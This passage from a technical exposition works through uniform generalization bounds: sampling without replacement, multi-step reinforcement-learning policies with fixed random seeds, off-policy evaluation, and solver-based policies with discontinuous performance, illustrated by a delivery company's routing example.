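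The same construction works for all policies at once. For every θ, the expected deviation with replacement, given the distinct instances, equals the deviation without replacement. The largest absolute value of an expectation is at most the expectation of the largest absolute value, so the expected uniform gap without replacement is at most the expected uniform gap with replacement. *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning* (Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft, 2014) reaches this result through a version of Hoeffding's comparison for vectors, here with one entry per policy. The comparison applies because the largest entry is a convex function of the vector.

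Exponentials are convex too, so Hoeffding's inequality, Bernstein's inequality and the net theorem also hold for draws without replacement. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (Yang, 2026) bounds the difference between the expected gaps with and without replacement. With replacement, the k-th draw repeats an earlier one with probability at most (k − 1)/N. If we swap each repeat for a fresh instance, we make at most n(n − 1)/(2N) swaps on average. Each swap changes the sample average by at most 2/n if all scores are within 1 of their mean, so the two expected gaps differ by at most (n − 1)/N. For 100 instances out of 20,000 this is 0.005, whereas the estimate of Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft, 2n²/N, is 1. For 10,000 instances, Yang's bound is 0.5, which is too large to be useful to the company.

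### Serfling's inequality

In 1974, Serfling proved an inequality that takes the size of the population into account. El-Yaniv and Pechyony (2014), in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications*, quote it for scores of 0 or 1, but it also holds for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. For a policy fixed in advance,

P(Fₙ(θ) − F(θ) > t) ≤ exp( −2nt² / (1 − (n − 1)/N) ).

Adding the bound for the other direction, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ

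|Fₙ(θ) − F(θ)| ≤ √( (1 − (n − 1)/N) · log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

In the running example, the new factor is almost exactly 1/2, and the bound falls from 0.0136 to 0.0096. To get 0.0136, the company now needs 6,667 distinct instances instead of 10,000 independent draws. For a sample of 500, the bound falls by just 1.3%, so the correction matters only when the sample is a large share of the archive.

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms*, prove a more general inequality that shows where such a factor comes from. It applies to any function of the sample that ignores the order of the draws and changes by at most c when one instance replaces another. Suppose the draws are revealed one at a time, and the i-th could be either x or x′. If x′ is the i-th draw and x is drawn later, swapping the two gives a sample with the same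 instances, so the function has the same value. The choice between x and x′ therefore matters only when x is not drawn later, which has probability (N − n)/(N − i). The i-th draw thus changes the function's expected value by at most c · (N − n)/(N − i).

When n is half of N, this is about c/2 for the first draw and c for the last. The squares add up to about c² · n · (1 − n/N), compared with c² · n in McDiarmid's inequality for independent draws. For the uniform gap G, c is 1/n, so with 95% probability G exceeds its expected value by at most 0.0087, compared with 0.012 for independent draws.

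At n = N, Serfling's factor is 1/N rather than 0. The remaining instances are also a random sample, of size N − n, so we can apply Serfling's inequality to F_rest and convert the result back with the identity. This changes the factor to (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/n), which is 0 at n = N.

### The net argument

Only two steps of the net argument change. Serfling's inequality replaces Hoeffding's at each net point, and the union bound works as before. In the last step, the identity reduces the cost of moving from a net point to a nearby θ. That move changes Fₙ and F_rest by at most Lη each, so it changes their difference by at most 2Lη, and Fₙ − F by at most 2Lη(1 − n/N). With probability at least 1 − δ,

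G ≤ √( (1 − (n − 1)/N) · (d·log(1 + 2R/η) + log(2/δ)) / (2n) ) + 2Lη · (1 − n/N).

At η = 0.0001, the bound falls from 0.074 to 0.052. The policy with the best sample average is then within 0.103 of the best in Θ, instead of 0.147.

For a network with a million parameters, the bound is still about 16, and no choice of n makes it useful. To beat the trivial limit of 1 − n/N, d·log(1 + 2R/η) + log(2/δ) must be below roughly 2n(1 − n/N). The right-hand side is largest at n = N/2, where it equals N/2, or 10,000. At η = 0.0001, the network can therefore have at most about 1,000 parameters.

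A fixed archive leaves fewer policies to count. Derbeko and colleagues point out that a learner who knows all N instances in advance can treat policies that make the same decision on every instance as one policy. Suppose the firm uses stopping rules with ten thresholds and samples 10,000 rounds without replacement from an archive of 20,000. Each threshold has at most 20,001 distinguishable positions, so there are at most 20,001^10 different rules. A union bound with Serfling's inequality then gives a uniform gap of at most 0.051 with 95% probability. The bound from random signs was 0.136 for the expected gap alone.

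For scores that vary continuously, Derbeko and colleagues suggest a net based on the average difference between two policies over the whole archive, so that a single instance where performance changes steeply has little effect on the size of the net.

### Random signs for a fixed list

Ordinary symmetrization pairs each sampled instance with one from a ghost sample and swaps some of the pairs at random. When sampling is without replacement, a swap can put an instance into a sample that already contains it. Such a sample could never have been drawn, so the swaps change the joint distribution of the two samples. The remaining instances could serve as the ghost sample, but only if there are exactly n of them, since otherwise some instances have no partner. An early bound by Lanckriet and colleagues covers only this case.

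El-Yaniv and Pechyony use a second random division of the entire archive as the ghost. Some instances fall on the same side in both divisions, and their contributions cancel. An instance that is in the sample the first time but not the second contributes its score times 1/n + 1/(N − n), and one that moves the other way contributes the same amount with the opposite sign. Each of these two events has probability p = n(N − n)/N². This suggests a random sign with three values:

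σᵢ = +1 with probability p, −1 with probability p, and 0 with probability 1 − 2p.

The transductive Rademacher complexity is

R_td = (1/n + 1/(N − n)) · E[ sup (σ₁ f(θ, x₁) + … + σ_N f(θ, x_N)) ],

where the supremum is over θ in Θ. If the company samples half of its archive, p is 1/4, and on average half of the signs are zero.

The signs in this definition are independent. In a real division they are not, because exactly n instances must end up in the sample. Correcting for this adds a term to the bound. With q = 1/n + 1/(N − n), the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every θ,

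Fₙ(θ) − F_rest(θ) ≤ R_td + 5.05 · q · √min(n, N − n) + √( S · q · log(1/δ) / 2 ),

where S is a number just above 1. In the running example, the last two terms are 0.101 and 0.017. Subtracting 1/2 from every score beforehand halves the first of them, and the identity halves the total again, which leaves 0.034 for the gap to the population average. The net bound for everything was 0.052, so little room remains for R_td.

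The complexity also depends on every policy's scores on all 20,000 instances, which the company wanted to avoid computing. However, the company may inspect all the orders in the archive before it fixes the class of policies, as long as it draws the sample afterwards. If the instances were independent draws from an unknown distribution, it would have to fix the class before seeing any of them.

Shamir (2016), in *Without-Replacement Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Methods*, applies the same complexity to training itself. Many training programs shuffle a list of instances once and go through it in order, updating θ after each one. Before each step, the list is randomly divided into used and remaining instances, so R_td limits how much lower the average loss of θ can be on the used instances than on the remaining ones. Suppose the loss is a convex function of a weighted sum of features, with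 slope at most L, the features have length at most 1 and the weights have length at most B. Shuffling then adds at most 26.9 · BL/√N to the usual error of the training method. This bound shrinks at the same rate as the error for independent draws, but for B = 1, L = 10 and N = 20,000 it is 1.9.

### Splitting the sample at random

Tolstikhin, Zhivotovskiy and Blanchard (2015), in *Permutational Rademacher Complexity*, avoid both the additive term and the need for scores outside the sample. They divide the sample itself into two random halves, A and B. For a given sample, the permutational Rademacher complexity is

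Q = E[ sup |F_A(θ) − F_B(θ)| ],

where F_A and F_B are the averages on the two halves and the expectation is over the random splits. (The definition also allows unequal parts and a version without absolute values.) If n is even and exactly half of N, then

½ · E[Q] ≤ E[ sup |Fₙ(θ) − F_rest(θ)| ] ≤ E[Q].

The proof of the upper bound takes three steps.

1. Pick n/2 instances at random from the sample and n/2 from the rest. For every θ, the expected averages on these subsets are Fₙ(θ) and F_rest(θ).
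2. The largest difference between expected values is at most the expected value of the largest difference, so moving to the subsets can only increase the expected supremum.
3. The two subsets are disjoint random sets of n/2 instances from the archive. Drawing a sample of n and splitting it into random halves produces the same distribution, and the expected largest difference between such halves is E[Q].

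By the identity, the expected uniform gap is between a quarter and a half of E[Q].

We can also write Q with random signs, exactly half of them +1 and half −1. If one policy scores 0 on every instance and another scores 1 on every instance, neither has a gap, and Q for the pair is zero. But their ordinary Rademacher complexity is of order 1/√n, because it uses independent signs, which rarely balance exactly. Q is also never much larger than twice the ordinary complexity. For n = 10,000 it exceeds twice the ordinary complexity by at most 0.8%, so the expected uniform gap is at most about 1.01 times the ordinary complexity, compared with 2 times for independent draws.

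Q changes little when one sampled instance changes, so the company can use its value on the actual sample. With 95% probability, for every θ, Fₙ(θ) − F(θ) is at most Q/2 + 0.019. One random split is enough to estimate Q, though this adds another small error term. The company has to find the policy whose averages on the two halves differ most, which is an optimisation problem much like training. A search that stops too early will underestimate Q.

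### Local bounds

Counting only nearly optimal policies can again give an error of order d/n, under a condition on the variance. The condition is that, for some constant B and every policy, the mean squared difference in score between that policy and the best one is at most B times the difference between their average scores.

Tolstikhin, Blanchard and Kloft proved the first such bounds for general transductive learning in 2014. Let r be the level at which the complexity of the nearly optimal policies equals r, as in the calculation for independent draws. With probability at least 1 − exp(−x), the loss from choosing the best policy on the sample satisfies

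F(θ⋆) − F(θ̂) ≤ 51 · r/B + 17 · B · x · N/n².

For r = 0.001, B = 1 and x = 3, this bound is 0.061, compared with 0.103 from the net. But the comparison is only suggestive, because that value of r ignores the constants in the complexity. The last term is far too large for a small sample, since N/n² is 2 when n = 100. A second version replaces that term with one of order 1/n but raises a coefficient from 51 to 901, which gives 0.91 in the running example.

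Bounds for the remaining instances compare θ̂ with the best policy on those instances. In the 2014 version, the complexity terms include factors of N/n and N/(N − n), so the bound weakens when either part is a small share of the archive. Later work removes these factors. In the table, k is the size of the smaller part, and constants are omitted.

| Year of the bound | Sizes allowed | Term added to the complexity | Failure probability |
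|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Larger part far above k² | x/k | 3·exp(−x) + 3k²/(N − k) |
| 2026, first | Any | x · log₂(4k/δ)/k | 3·exp(−x) + 3δ |
| 2026, second | Any | x/k | 3·exp(−x) |

The 2025 bound comes from a conference paper by Yang. With 20,000 instances, its extra failure probability is below 0.05 only if the smaller part has at most 18 instances. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity* (Yang, 2023; manuscript revised in 2026) covers all sizes but adds a logarithm. This logarithm is about 22 for k = 10,000 and δ = 0.01.

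The second 2026 bound, from *Even Sharper Bounds*, removes the logarithm. Its proof is based on swapping one instance in the sample with one outside it. This keeps the sizes of both parts fixed, so the argument applies directly to the dependent draws. The resulting rate matches the one for independent draws, but the constants are large. With scores between 0 and 1, n = 10,000 and a failure probability of 0.05, the term of order x/k alone is above 0.7, so the company would get a tighter bound from the net.

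The rates are more informative for classification when some rule in the class labels every instance correctly. For a class of VC dimension d and a sample of at most half the list, an earlier result bounded the error of a rule that fits the sample by a term of order d·log(N/d)/n. Both 2026 papers replace N by n inside the logarithm, so a longer list no longer weakens the bound. No method can guarantee an expected error below (d − 1)/(16n) on every such problem, so only the logarithm and constants can be improved. Yang also removes the logarithm for a suitable randomised method.

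### The archive and next year's instances

All these bounds apply only to a fixed list of instances. If the company evaluates every policy on all 20,000 instances, the uniform gap is zero, but the bounds don't cover next year's orders, which are not on the list. The guarantee suits problems in which the list contains every instance that matters, such as labeling a known collection of images for a search engine.

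To cover future instances, the company can treat the archive as N independent draws from some distribution. A sample taken from the archive without replacement is then n independent draws from that distribution. The bounds for expected performance on future instances are therefore 0.014 for one policy and 0.074 for the ten-parameter class, compared with 0.0096 and 0.052 for performance on the archive. They are larger because the archive is itself a random sample. If scores have variance σ² under the distribution, sampling from the archive contributes σ²(1/n − 1/N) on average to the variance of the sample mean, and the archive itself contributes σ²/N, for a total of σ²/n. Even if the company trains on the whole archive, the bound for the ten-parameter class on future instances is 0.053.

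A theorem of Vapnik's, which Derbeko and colleagues restate and prove, connects the two settings more directly. If a bound on the difference between the sample and the remaining instances holds with a given probability for every possible list, it holds with the same probability when both parts are independent draws from one distribution. Given the combined list, every division into two parts of the required sizes is equally likely, so we can apply the bound to each possible list and average the failure probabilities.

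The company could therefore train on 250 days of orders and use the policy for the next 250. If all 20,000 instances are independent draws from one distribution, then with 95% probability the average performance in the two periods differs by at most 0.103 for every policy in the ten-parameter class. By the identity, this bound is twice 0.052. The argument also works under the weaker assumption that every ordering of the instances is equally likely, but steady growth in traffic over the 500 days would violate that too.

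## Policies that act over many steps

A policy that plans all of a day's routes in the morning makes one decision per instance. Suppose the delivery company instead assigns jobs as they come in. Every few minutes, its policy takes the current state (where the vehicles are and which jobs are waiting) as input and chooses an action, such as sending vehicle 3 to the next job. An instance now consists of T steps. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the score is the average reward. Training such policies is called reinforcement learning.

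### Why two policies do not share a sample

The proofs so far compare policies on the same sampled instances. When a policy acts repeatedly, its early actions change the states it meets later, so a recording of one policy's day does not show how another policy would have done. If vehicle 3 went north at nine o'clock, the recording does not show what would have happened at ten if it had gone south. Wang, Zheng and colleagues contrast this with ordinary prediction, where the data distribution stays fixed and the loss changes with the predictor. In reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed and the distribution of episodes (complete runs of T steps) changes with the policy.

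Running each policy with new random events works for a finite list of policies but not for a net, because two policies with almost equal parameters can get quite different scores when one run has heavier traffic.

### Fixing the random numbers in advance

Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, solve this problem by drawing all the random numbers before any policy runs. They assume a simulator that has no random number generator of its own. It is a function g that takes the state, the action and a random number p between 0 and 1, and returns the next state:

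s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, p_t).

For example, if a road is blocked with probability 1/3, g can return "blocked" when p is at most 1/3 and "clear" otherwise. Most simulations already work this way, so the programmer only has to supply the random numbers from outside.

Ng and Jordan define a scenario as a starting state together with its list of random numbers. For the company, a scenario is a sampled instance plus the random numbers for its simulated traffic. For a fixed scenario, a policy's score is a deterministic function of θ, and the policy's true performance is its expected score over scenarios. The company draws n scenarios once and scores every policy on all of them. Every bound for independent draws then applies, with scenarios in place of instances.

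In one of Ng and Jordan's experiments, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares, and its moves go in a random direction 20% of the time. The class contains 65,536 policies, so the plain union bound limits the uniform gap to 0.05 with about 3,000 scenarios. Far fewer were enough to find good policies. In another experiment, they trained a policy with 30 weights to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away, using only 30 scenarios of 500 steps. They trained ten policies and tested each on 50 rides, the longest of which covered about 1.07 km. Earlier work on the same simulator had reported rides of about 7 km. With 30 weights, 30 scenarios and L = 10, the net theorem gives a vacuous bound.

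### Conditions for infinite classes

When there are two possible actions, Ng and Jordan's first theorem bounds the number of scenarios needed for a given uniform gap by a polynomial in the VC dimension d of the policy class and the effective number of steps. The bound does not depend on how complicated the environment is, so only the policy class has to be simple.

In a fixed scenario with two actions per step, there are fewer than 2^T states at which the policy must decide, so n scenarios contain fewer than n·2^T such states. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (e·n·2^T/d)^d different patterns of decisions on these states, and each pattern determines all n scores. The logarithm of this bound is d·(T·log 2 + log(en/d)), which grows only linearly with T. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, Massart's bound with symmetrization limits the expected uniform gap to 0.29 for 50 steps and 0.39 for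 100.

With infinitely many actions, a simple policy class is not enough to guarantee uniform convergence. Ng and Jordan give an example in which each policy always takes the same action, and every action earns +1 or −1 with equal chance. Their simulator assigns each action its own set of random numbers, of total length 1/2, that lead to −1. For any finite sample of scenarios, some action's set contains none of the sampled numbers, so that action appears to earn +1 every time although its true average is 0. If all actions shared the same set, the simulator would describe the same environment but the estimates would converge, so convergence depends on the choice of simulator.

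Their main theorem for infinite action spaces adds a smoothness condition. A single step, with the policy and the simulator combined, must have Lipschitz constant at most B, and the reward must also be Lipschitz. Each coordinate of the next state must come from a class of limited pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. The number of scenarios is then polynomial in log B instead of B.

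Bartlett and Tewari (2006), in *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics*, replace the smoothness condition with a limit on computation. They assume that, given the random numbers, the policy, the transition and the reward can each be computed with at most τ arithmetic operations and comparisons. A run then takes at most 6τT operations. By a general result about such programs, the pseudo-dimension of the total reward is at most 4d(6τT + 3), where d is the number of parameters. This covers cases that the smoothness condition excludes, such as a linear system whose policies can take arbitrarily large actions.

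The theorem's explicit constants are large. With ten parameters, 50 steps, τ = 100 and total reward scaled between 0 and 1, the theorem requires about 460 billion scenarios to guarantee a uniform gap of at most 0.1 with 95% probability.

Bartlett and Tewari also show why some condition on the repeated steps is necessary. In their example, the state is a number between −1 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each policy has a finite set of special points. The policy moves from a special point to 0, and from any other positive state to a point just below 0. From 0 it stays at 0, and from any negative state it moves to −1 and stays there. After one step, all the policies look nearly the same. After two, a policy is at 0 if it started from one of its special points and at −1 otherwise, so the class can memorise any finite set of starting states, like the table of student ID numbers. For every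 training method, there is a distribution of starting states for which the expected loss is nearly the full difference in reward between staying at 0 and staying at −1 from the second step on. Each policy has Lipschitz constant 1 everywhere except at 0.

Wang and colleagues assume that the transition, the policy and the reward are all Lipschitz and that scenarios are independent, although the random numbers within a scenario may be dependent. With high probability, the gap for every policy is at most the Rademacher complexity of the total reward plus a term of order 1/√n. They bound this complexity by calculating how fast the total reward can change with θ.

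### How a small change grows

Run two policies, with parameters θ and θ′, on the same scenario. Let Δ be the distance between θ and θ′, and D_t the distance between the two states after t steps. Five constants limit the effect of each change:

- a: change in the next state per unit of change in the current state, with the action held fixed
- b: change in the next state per unit of change in the action
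- c: change in the action per unit of change in the state
- k: change in the action per unit of change in θ
- ρ: change in the reward per unit of change in the state

At step t, the two actions differ by at most c·D_t + k·Δ, because both the states and the parameters differ. The next states therefore differ by at most

D_{t+1} ≤ a·D_t + b·(c·D_t + k·Δ) = ν·D_t + b·k·Δ, where ν = a + bc.

Both runs start in the same state, so D₀ = 0. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

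D_t ≤ b·k·Δ·(1 + ν + … + ν^(t−1)) = b·k·Δ·(ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1).

The last expression requires ν ≠ 1. Multiplying by ρ and adding up the steps, we find that the total reward has Lipschitz constant

ρ·b·k·[ (ν − 1)/(ν − 1) + (ν² − 1)/(ν − 1) + … + (ν^T − 1)/(ν − 1) ].

If ν is below 1, each term is at most 1/(1 − ν), so the sum grows linearly with T and the Lipschitz constant L of the average reward stays bounded. If ν is above 1, the sum grows like ν^T. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) extends the calculation to policies that process camera images before acting. The image processor's Lipschitz constant then multiplies bc in ν.

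The formula for ν can be very pessimistic, because it adds two effects that may cancel. Suppose the next state is the current state plus the action, and the policy's action corrects half of any deviation. Then a = b = 1 and c = 1/2, so ν is 1.5, although deviations halve at every step. Ng and Jordan's condition avoids this by limiting the combined step instead of its parts.

Still, a true growth factor above 1 is realistic. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a 2025 paper on training methods, notes that nearby runs typically move apart exponentially in many simulated control tasks, so a small parameter update can change performance a lot.

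### L or its logarithm

The table shows how much this growth matters when ρ·b·k = 1, using the values of the running example (n = 10,000 scenarios, d = 10 parameters in the unit ball and δ = 0.05). The single-net bound uses a radius η for which 2Lη = 0.002. The last column omits an unspecified constant.

| ν | Steps T | Lipschitz constant of total reward | L (average reward) | Single-net bound | L·√(d/n) |
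|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 410 | 8.2 | 0.073 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 910 | 9.1 | 0.073 | 0.29 |
| 1.1 | 50 | 12,300 | 246 | 0.084 | 7.8 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 1.5 million | 15,100 | 0.096 | 480 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^13 | 0.142 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| 2 | 100 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 0.194 | 8 × 10^26 |

The single-net bound grows much more slowly than L because it depends on L only through its logarithm. A radius of order 1/ν^T adds about d·T·log ν to the logarithm of the covering number, so for large T the bound grows like √(d·T·log ν/n). With ν = 2, going from 50 to 100 steps multiplies L by more than 10^14 but raises the bound by only 36%.

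Dudley's entropy integral, which comes from chaining, can give either kind of growth. The covering number of the scores at radius r is at most (1 + 2L/r)^d. Two scores can never differ by more than 1, so the integral can stop at r = 1, where it is of order √(d·log L). If we ignore this limit and use only the Lipschitz condition, the scores might differ by an amount of order L, and the integral has to run up to about L. Substituting r = Lu then gives

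∫₀^L √( d·log(1 + 2L/r) ) dr = L·√d · ∫₀¹ √( log(1 + 2/u) ) du.

The integral on the right is a constant between 1 and 2, so the bound is proportional to L. With the limit at 1, the bound on the expected gap for ν = 2 and T = 100 is 6.2. The constants in chaining make this bound vacuous, but it is only about four times the 1.5 that the same formula gave for L = 10.

The published bounds differ in the same way.

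| Bound | What represents the repeated steps | Growth of the bound with T, when ν or B exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Jordan, smooth dynamics | log B | roughly T |
| Bartlett and Tewari | number of operations, τT | √T |
| Wang and colleagues | L | ν^T |
| Lyu and colleagues | L | ν^T |
| Single net over θ | log L | √T |

Ng and Jordan's bound grows faster than √T because their proof covers the possible dynamics at each of the T steps separately. Each cover needs a resolution of order B^(−T), so the logarithm of the combined cover's size grows like T²·log B. Covering θ directly avoids this, because the same θ controls every step. Ng and Jordan state that they did not seriously try to tighten such factors.

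Wang and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity by a constant times L·√(d/n), and Lyu and colleagues obtain the same expression multiplied by the radius of the parameter space. Lyu and colleagues use L to limit how far a policy's list of scores can be from the average list, but their assumption of bounded rewards would limit this distance without L. The exponential growth in these two bounds therefore comes from the proof technique and does not show that long episodes need exponentially more data.

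The logarithm helps only with sampling error. Suppose the real environment differs from the simulator by up to ζ in each next state. Wang and colleagues use the same recursion to show that the expected total reward then changes by at most ρζ times the sum in square brackets above. For ν = 1.1, ρ = 1 and ζ = 0.001, this bound is 12 after 50 steps, when the largest possible total reward is 50. After 100 steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible total reward.

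L may be infinite when the number of steps is not fixed. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) study endless runs with rewards t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, for some γ below 1. States stay within a bounded region, but the distance between nearby runs grows like exp(λt). If λ exceeds −log γ, they show that performance changes by at most a constant times Δ^α, where Δ is the distance between the two policies' parameters and α = (−log γ)/λ is below 1. For γ = 0.99 and exp(λ) = 1.1, α is about 0.105, so halving this bound requires parameters about 700 times closer together.

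A net still works under this weaker condition if the same constant applies throughout Θ. In the running example, with a constant of 1 and scores between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.18. But training can become much harder, because performance may have no gradient and gradient-based methods can stop far from the best sample score. This shortfall adds to the 2ε in the guarantee.

### Environments that cannot be replayed

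Fixing the random numbers requires a simulator, or records of events that do not depend on the policy. The company can probably replay old orders, since customers would have ordered the same things whichever vehicle delivered them, but it can't replay a driver's reaction to an assignment the driver never received. Ng and Jordan point out that even a physical system that can be reset to any state does not readily provide the function g, because nobody can make its random events repeat.

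Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume independent episodes instead of fixed random numbers. They measure how much value a policy's actions lose relative to the best actions, and bound the gap in this loss between training and deployment. Even if the environment stays the same, their bound contains the term L_Π·T·√(2·log|A|), which does not shrink as the number of episodes grows. Here |A| is the number of actions and L_Π measures how strongly the policy affects the distribution of states. The independence assumption is doubtful during training because each new policy depends on the earlier episodes.

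Off-policy evaluation uses episodes recorded under one policy to estimate the performance of another. Importance sampling, a classical method, weights each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. This weight is a product of one ratio per step. If the old policy chose between two actions by tossing a coin and the new one is deterministic, only one episode in 2^50, or about 10^15, matches the new policy's actions for 50 steps.

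When the numbers of states S and actions A are finite, a much better method is to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the recorded steps, then calculate the value of any policy in this estimated model. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) use this method in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Each recorded step helps to evaluate every policy that might take the same action in the same state, so a policy no longer has to match an entire episode.

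Their bounds are uniform, meaning that they hold for a whole class of policies at once. They depend on d_m, the smallest nonzero probability that the old policy reaches a particular state and takes a particular action at a given step. The old policy must also have some chance of reaching every state that any policy could reach. The table gives the number of episodes needed for an error of at most ε in total reward, ignoring constants and logarithms. The example has 50 steps, 100 states, 5 actions, d_m = 1/500 and ε = 5, a tenth of the largest possible total reward.

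| Policies evaluated | Episodes needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed policy | T²/(d_m·ε²) | 50,000 |
| All policies close to the best in the estimated model | T³/(d_m·ε²) | 2.5 million |
| All deterministic policies | T³S/(d_m·ε²) | 250 million |
| All policies | T⁴S/(d_m·ε²) | 12.5 billion |

The result for deterministic policies follows from a union bound over all A^(TS) of them. The logarithm of this number is TS·log A, which adds a factor of TS to the requirement for one policy. Finding a good policy requires the guarantee only for policies close to the best in the estimated model. Yin and colleagues prove that this guarantee's dependence on T, d_m and ε is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

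With infinitely many states, counting transitions is impossible, so the guarantees rely on assumptions about the form of the value function. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that recorded episodes are enough to evaluate one fixed policy efficiently if two conditions hold. Every policy's expected future reward must be a linear function of known features, and the data must cover, up to a constant factor, every distribution of states that a policy can produce.

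A policy that acts over many steps also needs a uniform guarantee when it is evaluated on the data used to choose it. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026), for example, the algorithm evaluates its current policy using all earlier episodes, including those used to learn it. The proof therefore gives error bounds that hold for all policies and all value estimates at once.

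As with the records of telephone calls, none of these methods can evaluate actions that are missing from the data. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls coverage the binding constraint for learning from records and notes that without it, reliable improvement requires further assumptions. When coverage is poor, Steier advises waiting for more data before deploying a new policy.

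## Policies whose performance jumps as parameters change

The net theorem requires a finite Lipschitz constant. The company's solver-based routing rule does not have one because its routes switch abruptly at some values of θ.

### A jump at every switch of route

Suppose a vehicle can drive through town or around it. The detour takes 50 minutes. For the town route, the policy predicts 40 minutes plus θ minutes for each set of roadworks, and the solver picks the route with the lower predicted time. On a day with two sets of roadworks, the vehicle goes through town if θ is below 5 and takes the detour if θ is above 5. If the town route always scores 0.4 and the detour always scores 0.9, then on that day

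f(θ, x) = 0.4 for θ < 5, and 0.9 for θ > 5.

The values 4.99 and 5.01 differ by 0.02 and their scores differ by 0.5, so L would have to be at least 25. For 4.9999 and 5.0001 it would have to be at least 2,500, and it grows without bound as the two values approach 5 from either side, so no finite L works.

Performance is therefore piecewise constant in θ. Each day contributes at most one jump, which is at 2.5 on a day with four sets of roadworks, so the sample average is a step function with at most n jumps. Its slope is zero between jumps, so gradient-based training has no information there about which way to move θ.

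The net argument fails at its last step because the nearest net point, however close, may lie on the other side of a jump. If every day has two sets of roadworks, all the jumps coincide and the averages change by 0.5 at once.

But the uniform gap is still small. In this example, Fₙ(θ) − F(θ) is half the difference between the share of sampled days on which the policy takes the detour and the share for the whole archive. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest difference between these two shares over all θ by √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), which is the same as Hoeffding's bound for a single θ. With 95% probability, G is at most 0.0068. So the jumps invalidate only the proof, and we can repair it by either smoothing the jumps or counting the pieces between them.

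### Adding noise to the solver's objective

Aubin-Frankowski and colleagues smooth the jumps by adding random noise to the predictions before the solver uses them. In the two-route example, let the noise be normal with standard deviation λ and add it to the difference between the two predicted times. With two sets of roadworks, the policy now takes the detour with probability Φ((2θ − 10)/λ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its mean score is

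f_λ(θ, x) = 0.4 + 0.5 · Φ((2θ − 10)/λ).

The slope is steepest at θ = 5, where it is 0.4/λ, so L is finite.

The same approach works for the full routing rule. Suppose an instance has D arrows and the noise on each has standard deviation λ/√D, so the whole noise vector has a typical length of λ. The derivative of the smoothed score in any direction is the expected value of the score times a standard normal variable, divided by λ/√D. For scores between 0 and 1, this expected value is at most 0.4, so the smoothed score changes by at most 0.4·√D/λ per unit of change in the arrow scores.

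However, the smoothed policy is not exactly the one the company wanted. The noise changes the routes only if it moves the arrow scores across a boundary where the solver switches routes. The paper calls the probability of reaching such a boundary the fan-crossing probability, and shows that smoothing changes a policy's performance by at most twice this probability. In the two-route example with λ = 1 minute, the smoothed score at θ = 6 is 0.89 instead of 0.9, but at θ = 5.1 it is only 0.69.

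To bound the bias for all θ, Aubin-Frankowski and colleagues need to ensure that few predictions fall close to a boundary. Their density condition requires that, for every θ, the arrow scores of a random instance have a probability density below a fixed constant on a bounded region. The probability that the scores lie within distance r of any one boundary is then at most a constant times r. Summing this bound over the boundaries gives a bias of at most Cλ for some constant C.

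This linear rate is the best possible in general. In the paper's example with two options, the better option's predicted advantage is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The solver always picks the better option without noise, but noise makes it pick the worse one with average probability λ/√(2π), or about 0.4λ, for small λ.

The density condition is demanding. It fails at θ = 0, where all arrows have the same score and every solution ties. The company can exclude small θ without losing any policy, since multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change the solution the solver returns. Features that take only a few values can also violate the condition. A weaker condition still gives a bias of order λ^τ for any τ below 1, up to logarithmic factors. Alternatively, adding a small fixed amount of noise to the predictions guarantees a bounded density, but the bound grows exponentially with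 the number of arrows. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each arrow, the bound is about a million for 10 arrows and 10^60 for 100.

A finite archive cannot satisfy the condition exactly, because 20,000 instances give at most 20,000 different predictions for each θ. For such an archive, the bias depends on the share of instances whose predictions are close enough to a switching point for the noise to change the decision. If the company also adds the noise each morning when it uses the policy, the bound includes the bias only for the best policy θ⋆. If it adds the noise only during training, the bound also includes the bias for the trained policy.

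### Does the sampling error grow as the noise shrinks?

For scores between 0 and 1, Theorem 3 of the paper states that with probability at least 1 − δ the uniform gap of the smoothed policies is at most

(1/(λ√n)) · ( 1.32·A·I·√D + 4·√log(8/δ) ).

Here A is the maximum change in the arrow scores per unit change in θ, D is the largest number of arrows, and I is Dudley's entropy integral for the parameter space. The gap is thus of order 1/(λ√n). Balancing it against a bias of order λ suggests a λ of order n^(−1/4). The total error is then also of order n^(−1/4), so halving the error would take 16 times as many instances.

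The second term accounts for the confidence level. With λ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 4·√log(160)/10, or about 0.90, which is nine-tenths of the score's range. For ten weights in the unit ball, 100 arrows and A = 1, the complexity term adds about 5.6.

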